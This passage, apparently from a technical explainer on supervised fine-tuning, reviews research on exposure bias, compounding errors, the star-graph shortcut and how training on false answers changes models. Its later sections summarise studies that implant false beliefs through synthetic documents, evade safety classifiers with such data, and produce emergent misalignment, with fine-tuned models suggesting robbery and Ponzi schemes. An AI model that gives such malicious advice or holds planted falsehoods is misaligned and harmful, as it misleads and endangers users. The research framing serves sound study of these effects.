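The two effects can also be separated. If a developer set the loss mask to 0 for "Sydney" and left the rest of the answer alone, the model would no longer learn to produce "Sydney" from that token, but it would still learn to continue from it. This matters whenever "Sydney" enters the prefix another way, for instance because the model sampled it at a probability of 0.25 or a user's question assumed it. A demonstration that read "The capital is Sydney. No, that's wrong, it is Canberra" would instead teach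 the model to correct the error, but it would also teach the model to make the error unless the developer masked "Sydney".

The loss gives "Sydney", the word that makes the answer wrong, the same weight as "which". *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training web-browsing agents, notes that the standard averaged loss weights every token equally, whether it belongs to the action the agent carries out or to filler in its reasoning.

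### Exposure bias

By the chain rule of probability, the token losses add up to the negative log-probability of the whole answer. A model that exactly matched the demonstrator's next-token probabilities after every prefix the demonstrator could produce would therefore generate whole answers with the same probabilities as the demonstrator, even though teacher forcing never trained it on prefixes it generated itself.

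A fine-tuned model eventually writes a token that its demonstrator would not have written, and the new prefix may be unlike anything in the demonstrations. The loss has no term for what the model writes next, so training doesn't reward a recovery or penalise a second mistake. Researchers call this mismatch between training prefixes and generated prefixes exposure bias, and some also use the name for the growing errors that result. The model may still recover, because its pretraining text included many mistakes and corrections, but fine-tuning trains recovery only if the demonstrations also include mistakes and their corrections.

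In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how earlier errors affect later answers. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs when it had to answer without written reasoning.

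Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors didn't automatically count against later turns. With an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Larger models were no less affected, but models that wrote a reasoning trace before answering were unaffected.

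Sinha and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from training models to predict likely continuations. The models they tested had been through several kinds of training, so the experiment can't isolate the contribution of fine-tuning. The results also fit two explanations. A model may do badly after an error because its training data rarely included such prefixes, which is exposure bias. Or the data may have included many of them, and the model learned that one error tends to come with others, so it makes more errors after one of its own. Flawed demonstrations could teach this pattern, since a careless demonstrator often makes several mistakes in the same answer.

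*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) looks for exposure bias by comparing a student model's next-token probabilities after its own text with those after a teacher's text. The student had 4 billion parameters and had trained on text from larger teachers. The paper treats the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities as evidence of exposure bias. This evidence is hard to interpret because different texts call for different next words, so even a perfect student would show some divergence. The teachers' predictions also diverged between the two kinds of text, and the divergence increased as the text grew longer.

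### How errors could compound

Suppose that at every token a model has a 0.1 percent chance of deviating from what its demonstrator would have written. The chance of at least one deviation in an answer of 1,000 tokens is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The same model would deviate in only about 10 percent of 100-token answers. A deviation need not be an error, since the model may write "large" where the demonstrator wrote "big", or begin with "Canberra is" instead of "The capital is". The calculation therefore doesn't show that long answers must fail, although critics of language models often use it to argue this. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the general formula for prompts with exactly one correct response. The calculation also assumes that the chance of deviating is the same at every token and that the model never corrects itself. In practice, most of the risk comes from a few tokens,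 such as the name of the city.

The cost of a deviation depends on what happens afterwards. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound for the general case of a learner whose own actions determine the situations it will face. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a wrong action at each step, measured in situations that the expert encounters, and let $T$ be the number of steps. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from its first mistake, and every later step is also wrong. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$ wrong steps. Since the chance of making the first mistake at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected number of wrong steps is at most

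$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\, T (T+1)}{2}$$

which grows with the square of the length. With a chance of one in 10,000 per step, the limit is about 0.5 wrong steps in a sequence of 100 and about 50 in a sequence of 1,000. If every mistake affected only its own step, the expected numbers would be 0.01 and 0.1.

The usual illustration is a self-driving car trained on recordings of a good driver. The car drifts slightly towards the edge of the road, which the recordings don't cover, so it steers worse and drifts further. To correct this, Ross and Bagnell trained over several rounds in which the learner gradually takes over from the expert, and tested the method on a racing game and on Mario Bros.

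### When longer answers do no extra harm

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound doesn't imply that plain imitation is unsuited to long tasks when the learner minimises cross-entropy. Many researchers had drawn that conclusion from the bound for more than a decade. The older argument bounds the error rate per step, then multiplies it by the task length to allow for the worst case. Either part of the argument can be tight by itself, but combining them can greatly overstate the harm.

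The reason is easiest to see when the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a given prompt. If some available model reproduces that demonstrator exactly, training will select a model that reproduces every demonstration in the dataset. A faulty model that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in the answer on 1 percent of prompts would match all of 1,000 random demonstrations with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. This probability doesn't depend on the length of the answers, because each demonstration tests the whole answer. The sum of the token losses also measures the whole answer, since it equals the answer's negative log-probability.

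Foster and colleagues prove a general version, which also covers demonstrators whose answers vary. They measure the difference between the model's distribution over whole answers and the demonstrator's by the Hellinger distance $D_H$, which is zero when the two are identical. If $\Pi$ is the set of available models and $n$ the number of demonstrations, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

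$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2 \log(|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}$$

If each answer receives a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most $D_H$ below the demonstrator's. With a million candidate models, 10,000 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the gap is at most about six percentage points, regardless of how long the answers are.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- One of the available models reproduces the demonstrator exactly, and training finds the model with the lowest loss.
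- The total score of an answer has a fixed range, as when a maths answer is simply right or wrong. If every token can gain or lose a point, the possible loss grows with the length again.
- The set of candidate models doesn't become more complex as answers get longer. Language models meet this condition fairly well, because they use the same weights at every position. A learner with a separate rule for each step would need more data for longer tasks.

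Ross and Bagnell's bound is still correct about how much damage a given error rate could do, but Foster and colleagues show that under these conditions training keeps the damage to the whole answer small. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert didn't grow with the length of the task. The results of their small tests of text generation with transformers were mostly similar, but less clear.

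### Demonstrators the model cannot represent

The first assumption fails when a small model imitates a much larger one, or when the demonstrator uses information that the learner doesn't have. Suppose each demonstration has 1,000 tokens, which are all correct in 99 percent of demonstrations and all wrong in the other 1 percent. Suppose also that the learner is too limited to take earlier tokens into account, so it must use the same probability, $c$, of writing a correct token at every position.

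Since 99 percent of tokens in the data are correct, cross-entropy is lowest at $c = 0.99$. That model writes an entirely correct 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. At $c = 0.9999$ it would succeed 90 percent of the time, but its average loss per demonstration would be 92 instead of 56, because it would give much lower probability to the wrong tokens in the corrupted files. Training therefore selects the far worse model. With ten-token answers, the selected model would still be right 90 percent of the time, so the damage grows with length.

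A learner that can use its prefix avoids this problem, because the first token shows whether the answer is corrupted and the rest is then predictable. Such a learner can match the demonstrator exactly and write correct answers 99 percent of the time. In the other 1 percent, it starts with a wrong token and continues with wrong tokens to the end, as in the corrupted demonstrations.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse such failures in general in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the best available model is at a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, the model with the lowest cross-entropy can be at a distance of around $\varepsilon^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, up to the largest possible value. For $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and 1,000 tokens, the distance grows a thousandfold, to about 0.1. The ratio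 can even be unlimited, because a model that gives zero probability to a single token in the data has an infinite loss, so training won't select it even if it is otherwise the best one.

Changing the loss can help with the unlimited case, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that sums per-token losses can still multiply the error by a factor proportional to the sequence length. A known statistical method avoids this growth by comparing models on whole sequences, but it is impractical to compute. They also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant, even for a simplified kind of language model.

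An experiment in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports this account. In its simulated tasks, learners imitated experts who could observe more than the learners could, and the learners' errors grew strongly with task length. The paper contrasts this with the experiments by Foster and colleagues, in which the learner could represent the expert, and concludes that such a mismatch between learner and expert may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. It is uncertain how far this conclusion applies to a given fine-tuning run, because nobody can directly check whether a large network could represent its demonstrators.

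### Matching a demonstrator who makes slips

Even when all the assumptions hold, Foster and colleagues guarantee only that the model will do about as well as its demonstrator. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask what it would take to do better. They imagine an ideal expert whose choice at each step is kept with probability $1 - \eta$ and otherwise replaced by noise. The learner observes only the resulting noisy choices and has to perform as well as the ideal expert.

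The number of demonstrations needed to learn from demonstrations alone can grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-T}$. With slips at 1 percent of tokens ($\eta = 0.01$) and answers of 1,000 tokens ($T = 1000$), this factor is more than 23,000. It is so large because long answers without a single slip are rare. The difficulty begins at about one slip per answer, so long answers can be affected even when slips are rare. Sriraman and colleagues also show that the exponential growth disappears if the learner can write its own answers and ask the same noisy expert what it would have written at each point.

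These are worst-case results, and many tasks will be easier. But in two experiments by Sriraman and colleagues, their method of training on the model's own answers outperformed imitation of fixed demonstrations by a large margin, though both experiments used artificial noise. In one, small models learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 from an expert whose steps were corrupted 20 percent of the time. In the other, a teacher solved GSM8K problems while sampling at a temperature of 4, which makes unlikely tokens far more common.

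### A path-finding task with low loss and wrong answers

The theory of compounding errors assumes a model that is nearly right at each token. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a task in which teacher forcing fails to produce such a model, even though every demonstration is correct. Each problem describes a star-shaped graph, with several arms extending from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The answer is the path from the centre to the goal.

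For example, the prompt might list the connections 5→2, 7→3, 3→9 and 7→5 and ask for the path from 7 to 2, which is 7, 5, 2. The only decision is whether to go first to 3 or to 5. Working backwards from the goal makes this easy, because only 5 leads to 2 and only 7 leads to 5.

They trained three models on 200,000 such problems: a small GPT-style transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The nodes had random labels from 0 to 99, and the training and test graphs always had the same number of arms and the same length. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which GPT-2 Large produced the whole path, under standard training and two variations. In the first variation, the model had to write the path backwards. In the second, called teacherless training, uninformative dummy tokens replaced the answer in the prefix, so the model had to predict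 all the nodes from the prompt alone.

| Arms | Nodes in the path | Guessing | Standard | Backwards | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to a shortcut that teacher forcing makes available. Once the prefix contains one node of the correct path, the model can find the next by looking up a single connection in the prompt, without considering the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The shortcut works for every node except the first one after the centre. To confirm that the models used it, they put the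 first node of a randomly chosen arm into the prefix. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models then followed that arm to its end more than 95 percent of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

This failure barely raises the average loss. Suppose a model gives each arm of a two-armed graph a probability of 0.5 and predicts everything else perfectly. On a 20-node path, its loss is 0.69 on one token and zero on the other 19, for an average of 0.035. Under teacher forcing it predicts 97.5 percent of the tokens correctly, but half of the paths it generates are wrong. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models also memorised the first steps of the training problems, reaching perfect accuracy on them.

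The model fails because it doesn't learn to make the first step, not because errors compound. When the small transformer received the correct first step, it completed nearly all paths correctly, even those with 40 nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the later nodes could have taught it to trace the path backwards, but the shortcut lets it predict them without learning to do so. In support of this, GPT-2 Large did no better than guessing even when trained on the first step alone. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without the shortcut, and the shortcut removes the help that the rest of the answer might have given.

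*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces the failure, but the interpretation of that failure is disputed. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) confirmed that small transformers fail on the original task, even with only nine nodes and a constant supply of new graphs. He also showed that modest changes make small versions learnable, in most cases with ordinary teacher forcing. Hiding or replacing some answer tokens in the prefix helped, as did naming a random node of the correct arm in the prompt instead of always the last one, or mixing graphs of different sizes. Frydenlund agrees that the shortcut absorbs much of the training signal. But several of these changes leave it available, so he concludes that it is not the only cause of the difficulty and that a model can learn the task while the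 shortcut remains. He thinks the model needs easier versions of the same problem to build on, which the original design does not provide.

Frydenlund also doubts that the task tests planning. In one variation, the model first had to list the first and last nodes of every arm in sorted order, which requires no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 training runs solved the task, which suggests that connecting the two ends of an arm is the hard part. None of his own solutions kept working as the graphs grew, and under conditions closer to the original experiment, one of them, naming a random node, succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. The supply of data also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) attributes weaker results for two competing methods to its use of a fixed set of 200,000 problems instead of new graphs in every batch.

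Another way to make the first step learnable is to change what the model predicts. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) uses small star graphs to compare ordinary training with training to predict the next two tokens at once. The models trained to predict two tokens learned to start from the goal and work backwards, and an eight-layer model did the same on graphs with five arms.

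Frydenlund's results refute the claim that next-token prediction can't learn this kind of task, but they don't change the finding that a model can predict nearly every demonstrated token and still give the wrong answer. How often this happens in ordinary text is less clear. Bachmann and Nagarajan speculate that models trained on novels might learn to write a plot twist's resolution without learning to prepare for it, and *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simple tasks meant to represent creative work. But Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models or ordinary text generation, and Frydenlund warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search problems in natural language.

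## How models learn from fluent but false answers

In the graph problems, the models answered wrongly even though every demonstration was correct. False demonstrations are a more direct danger, but the gradient on a single token doesn't determine how much false data it takes to change a model's answers, or how far the change spreads. Researchers have tested this by deliberately training models on false statements. In some experiments, the models adopted the specific falsehood, and in others they also began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Some false claims had little effect, mainly those that contradicted basic knowledge.

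### The share of false answers

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the share of false statements directly. They chose 52 questions and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one, such as the cheetah and the tiger for the fastest animal. They wrote each pair in many forms, including news items, forum posts, encyclopedia entries and several question formats. They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on these texts for 12,000 steps. The table gives the results for different shares of false texts, with ranges across the four models.

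| Share of texts with the false answer | Share of the models' answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model |

The false answers replaced correct ones. Answers that were unclear or matched neither candidate typically made up 25 to 35 percent of the total, regardless of the share of false texts. Among the remaining answers, roughly 7 to 14 percent were false in the first case and 36 to 51 percent in the second. These figures are fairly close to the shares of false texts, as expected, because the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in its data.

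This experiment used continued pretraining on a corpus containing only texts about the chosen questions, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning a fact may occur once among thousands of unrelated answers. The evidence on how the share of correct answers affects supervised fine-tuning is weaker. Ouyang, T and Jin (*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, in which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the answers were correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply between 10 and 25 percent correct and then levelled off, while in coding it rose more gradually. When most of the data was wrong, models trained on subtle errors performed better in their subject than models trained on obvious ones.

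The paper's abstract describes the damage from 10 to 25 percent incorrect answers as dramatic, but its results section calls the same effect insignificant. The paper also uses the original GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, as its data point for 100 percent correct answers, so the comparison can't separate the harm done by false answers from the harm done by fine-tuning itself.

### How much repetition a false fact needs

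Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, varied the number of texts. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write documents from that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They call this method synthetic document fine-tuning. Each document had about 500 tokens, and the training data included an equal number of ordinary web pages.

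They compared runs with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to answer in line with the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Churina and colleagues saw a shift after only about 100,000 tokens when all their texts were false. Their models were much smaller and their tests more direct, and most of their texts were probably shorter and closer to the test questions.

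Slocum and colleagues trained models on fewer distinct documents, repeating each one more often to keep the number of training steps constant. The models learned the more plausible false claims just as well, but learned the least plausible ones less well. For one of the least plausible claims, the share of answers consistent with it fell from 80 to 50 percent when the model trained on 2,000 distinct documents instead of 40,000.

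Variety mattered more for how widely the model applied a fact. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to change its answers to direct questions, but training on many types of document made it much more likely to apply the false fact in tasks that only touched on it. The apparent authority of the source made little difference, whether the documents cited invented people and institutions, well-known ones, or none. Stating the false claim clearly and consistently greatly helped the model learn it.

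In a variation close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, Slocum and colleagues turned the false facts into conversations between a user and an assistant. In one, a user planning a baking course asks for reading on oven temperatures. The assistant replies that professionals universally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), supports this with invented science and recommends several textbooks. Training only on the assistant's replies, with the standard loss mask excluding the user's messages, implanted the false facts less well than training on documents. When they also trained on the user's messages, the conversations worked as well as the documents, probably because those messages also contained information about the false facts.

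### Stating a falsehood and believing it

A model that has learned to write "450°F" may have learned only that phrase. Slocum and colleagues therefore distinguish repeating a claim from believing it. They say a model believes a claim to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and has internal activations (the numbers the network computes before its output) that resemble those for true statements.

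By these standards, many of the implanted facts became beliefs. A model trained on the false baking temperature also used it when writing software for a smart oven. The researchers told the models that someone had just fine-tuned them on something false and asked them to answer from first principles. This lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. The false beliefs also mostly persisted through a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet, which pointed out contradictions. In a test on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning before the answer didn't consistently weaken them either.

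False facts placed in the prompt, without any training, were much more fragile. Models used them in related tasks but often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to strengthen such beliefs by training a model on documents that agree with facts stated in its prompt. This worked better than prompting alone, but models still abandoned these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs implanted by fine-tuning on 10,000 documents per fact.

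Training on implausible facts gave less consistent results. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the error. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and predict whether a statement is true. Standard probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, except in the most absurd cases. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model specifically to find implanted falsehoods, could still pick out all but the most plausible ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the claims the probe detects, because the probe might be detecting the unusual wording of the synthetic documents instead.

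Ordinary fine-tuning on many unrelated falsehoods can produce a sharper split between what a model writes and which answer it prefers. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking or sport. They had a model write a wrong answer to each question and then rewrite it three times to make it worse. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. One answer at the mildest level puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and another at the most extreme level has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

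On new questions, the fine-tuned models wrote answers about as wrong as those in their training data. But when they had to choose between a true and a false answer to the same questions, they still gave the true one a higher probability. Because the questions were new, the models can't have been repeating memorised answers and had instead learned a general tendency to answer wrongly. This tendency may depend on information about the right answer, since a model needs some to avoid that answer reliably.

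Churina and colleagues copied the original model's activations at one layer into the model trained on falsehoods. Copying a late layer's activations restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases, which suggests that the change from training is concentrated in the late layers. This result doesn't show that the trained model had kept the correct answer, because the copied activations came from the original model, which wasn't trained on the false texts.

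### From wrong advice to broader misbehaviour

What a model learns from false answers can affect its replies on subjects outside the training data. As Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

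Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and maths, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They fine-tuned each model on one of these sets of answers, then gave it 44 general prompts, such as one asking what it would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

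Training on wrong advice produced broad misalignment whichever subject it covered, while training on correct advice for the same questions did not. When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, a model trained only on bad car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so it doesn't depend on fine-tuning undoing such training.

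Models can become misaligned without imitating wrong answers. Wang and colleagues also trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. That model became misaligned too, although the training supplied only a score and no wrong text to copy.

To find out how much bad data causes misalignment, they mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it took 75 percent. Ouyang and colleagues used the same model and the same number of examples but found higher thresholds. In finance, health and law, they saw noticeable effects only when more than 75 percent of the data was wrong, and for code they saw none in any mixture. The two studies generated their data and graded the answers differently, so neither set of figures gives a safe level for other datasets.

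Error rates of this size do occur by accident. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports that a language model found at least one clearly false claim in 11 of 40 sampled training answers, all machine-written. But an answer with one accidental error differs from the deliberately bad advice in the OpenAI experiments, some of which told people never to see a doctor. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless human-written data, they saw only mild misalignment, and the misaligned models had also become slightly incoherent.

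Broad misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on general tests. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps, after which only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5 percent were misaligned after the same number of steps. At the end of training, however, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

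Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite 2026 work by Dubiński and colleagues, which found that diluting the bad data with good data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, can hide the misalignment from general tests while it persists on prompts that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both used general tests of this kind, so the thresholds they found may be too high.

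### Why wrong answers might spread

Wang and colleagues explain the spread by personas, the kinds of character whose writing a model learns to predict during pretraining. Some of these characters give bad advice. Making the model write more like such a character lowers the fine-tuning loss, because the bad advice in the training data becomes more probable. It also makes the other objectionable things that character says more probable.

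To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations into many features, few of which are active at any time. They looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning, then added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o or subtracted it from those of the misaligned models. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds mainly to toxic speech by morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features concern sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

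This feature's activity also rose substantially when only 5 percent of the code or health answers were bad, even though the models still had misalignment scores of zero. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar experiments on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Fine-tuning on medical, legal and security data led to misalignment rates of 27.5, 16.7 and 18.8 percent. Subtracting a single feature reduced these to 5.0, 3.3 and 6.7 percent. But that feature's automatically generated label is "Collective Mobilization Rhetoric", which doesn't obviously describe a villain. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a single feature can control much of the effect than that the feature represents a bad character.

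Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest instead that the misalignment comes from training a model to give answers it still represents as false. In their experiments, none of the training data was harmful in itself, but the less the original model represented the wrong answers as true, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning. In maths, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 percent with the mildest errors in the training data to more than 60 percent with the most extreme.

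For a closer test, they chose 12 recent events whose true outcomes the model strongly preferred, and fine-tuned models to state a false outcome for each, using two kinds of data. The first came from a model instructed to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The second came from a model given a coherent description of a world in which the false outcome had happened. Both sets of fine-tuned models stated the false outcome, but the data from the coherent description caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. Among the models trained on instructed answers, misalignment was higher when the model's activations still favoured the true outcome more strongly, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

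These correlations don't establish that the conflict itself is the cause, because the two datasets also differed in wording, and a simple classifier based on word counts could tell them apart. The results for subtle errors are also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found far more from extreme errors than from subtle ones. Part of the difference may come from grading. Wang and colleagues treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent and replaced them with new samples, and models trained on obviously wrong data gave more of these answers.

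The persona explanation and the conflict explanation may both be partly right, since someone who knowingly states falsehoods is a liar, and a liar is a kind of persona. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that activations associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism grew stronger as the training answers became more wrong. Their criticism applies more directly to using personas to screen data. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how strongly each dataset activated eight persona traits in the original model. The measurement distinguished false data from true data, but it didn't show which of the two false datasets would cause more misalignment. Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from changing a feature in already fine-tuned models, a test that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues didn't repeat.

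The false-fact datasets would also pass ordinary safety checks. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful text, flagged at most 2.2 percent of any one dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2 percent. Both flagged at least 76 percent of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Confident beliefs are slow to change

Fine-tuning doesn't always change a model's answers, even to questions from the training data. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned demonstrations into multiple-choice questions and tested the models trained on those demonstrations. Across ten datasets, an average of 15.3 percent of the demonstrations remained unlearned, meaning the model picked the demonstrated answer in fewer than 20 percent of repeated attempts.

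One of the five causes Xue and colleagues name is that the base model confidently held a different belief. As evidence, they report that further training on reliable texts about the disputed subjects reduced how often models' confident answers conflicted with the fine-tuning data. For example, the rate fell from 14.5 to 10.7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions. This shows that the extra training helps, but it would probably help with uncertain beliefs too. To show that confidence itself slows learning, one would have to compare how quickly a model learns from demonstrations it initially contradicted with varying degrees of confidence.

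The test may also overstate the problem, because the models were trained on written answers but tested on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that a model can write one answer and select another in a multiple-choice test, so the models might correctly reproduce some of the "unlearned" demonstrations in writing.

Xue and colleagues studied correct demonstrations that contradicted a model's mistakes. It is reasonable to infer from their work that a confident true belief resists false demonstrations in the same way, since the loss treats the two cases identically. Slocum and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Before training, they used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability that the original model gave to each of their 24 false facts. Training tended to be less successful at instilling facts with lower initial probabilities, and the logarithm of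 that probability explained around 60 percent of the variation in success on most of their tests.

This is compatible with the gradient on the logits being largest for the least probable tokens, because those tokens also have the largest gaps to close. Suppose that "Canberra" and "Sydney" are the only possible answers and that every demonstration says "Sydney". Sydney's logit starts about 6.9 below Canberra's if its initial probability is 0.001, but only about 1.1 below if its initial probability is 0.25. The table shows what happens with steps of size 0.1 applied directly to the logits.

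| Initial probability of Sydney | First push on Sydney's logit | Probability after one step | Steps until Sydney is the likelier answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0012 | 40 |

The push is a third larger in the second case, but the gap is more than six times as wide. The softmax also makes early progress hard to see in the probabilities. When Sydney starts at 0.001, the first step narrows the gap by a larger amount, but Sydney's probability rises by only 0.0002. A user would see no change for dozens of steps, and then the answer would change. A false claim that appears only once or twice in a dataset may therefore have almost no visible effect on a confident model, even though its gradient is close to the maximum.

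The jumps that Churina and colleagues observed are consistent with this explanation. Their models' preferences stayed almost constant for long stretches of training and then switched quickly to the false answer. The researchers counted a model's answer as false whenever the false answer was more probable than the true one, so a gap that closes steadily would look like a sudden change in their results.

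They also found that the model's preference shifted further towards the false answer on concrete, widely known facts than on specialised ones. This seems to count against resistance, because a model should be more confident about well-known facts. But they measured the model's preference after training, not how many steps the change took. Twelve thousand steps on texts about only 52 questions may be enough to overcome even a strong initial preference for the true answer, in which case the final preference would depend mostly on the training data and the wording of the answers. A fairer test of resistance would record how many false demonstrations it takes to change the model's answer on each fact.

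## When the trained model outperforms its demonstrators

Some models play better chess than anyone whose games they trained on, and some classify text more accurately than the model that labelled their training data. These results are the strongest objection to the claim that supervised fine-tuning copies its demonstrators' flaws. Even if a model's probabilities match how often its demonstrators gave each answer, the method of choosing one answer can filter out errors. Training may also end before the model has learned all the errors in its data. Both effects depend on whether the demonstrators make different mistakes or the same one.

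### Scattered and shared errors

A program that generates text can favour likely tokens more strongly by dividing every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before it applies the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}} = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ these are the model's own probabilities. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

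Suppose many people answer the same question, and 60 percent of them are right. The others split evenly over four wrong answers, so their errors are scattered. On a second question, 45 percent are right and the other 55 percent share a misconception, so they all give the same wrong answer. A model that matches these frequencies and samples at $T = 1$ is right 60 percent of the time on the first question and 45 percent on the second. At $T = 0.5$ the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The probability of a correct answer becomes

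$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2} = 0.90 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.45^2}{0.45^2 + 0.55^2} \approx 0.40$$

| Demonstrators' answers | Sampling at $T = 1$ | Sampling at $T = 0.5$ | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, 10% on each of four wrong answers | 60% right | 90% right | always right |
| 45% right, 55% on one wrong answer | 45% right | 40% right | always wrong |

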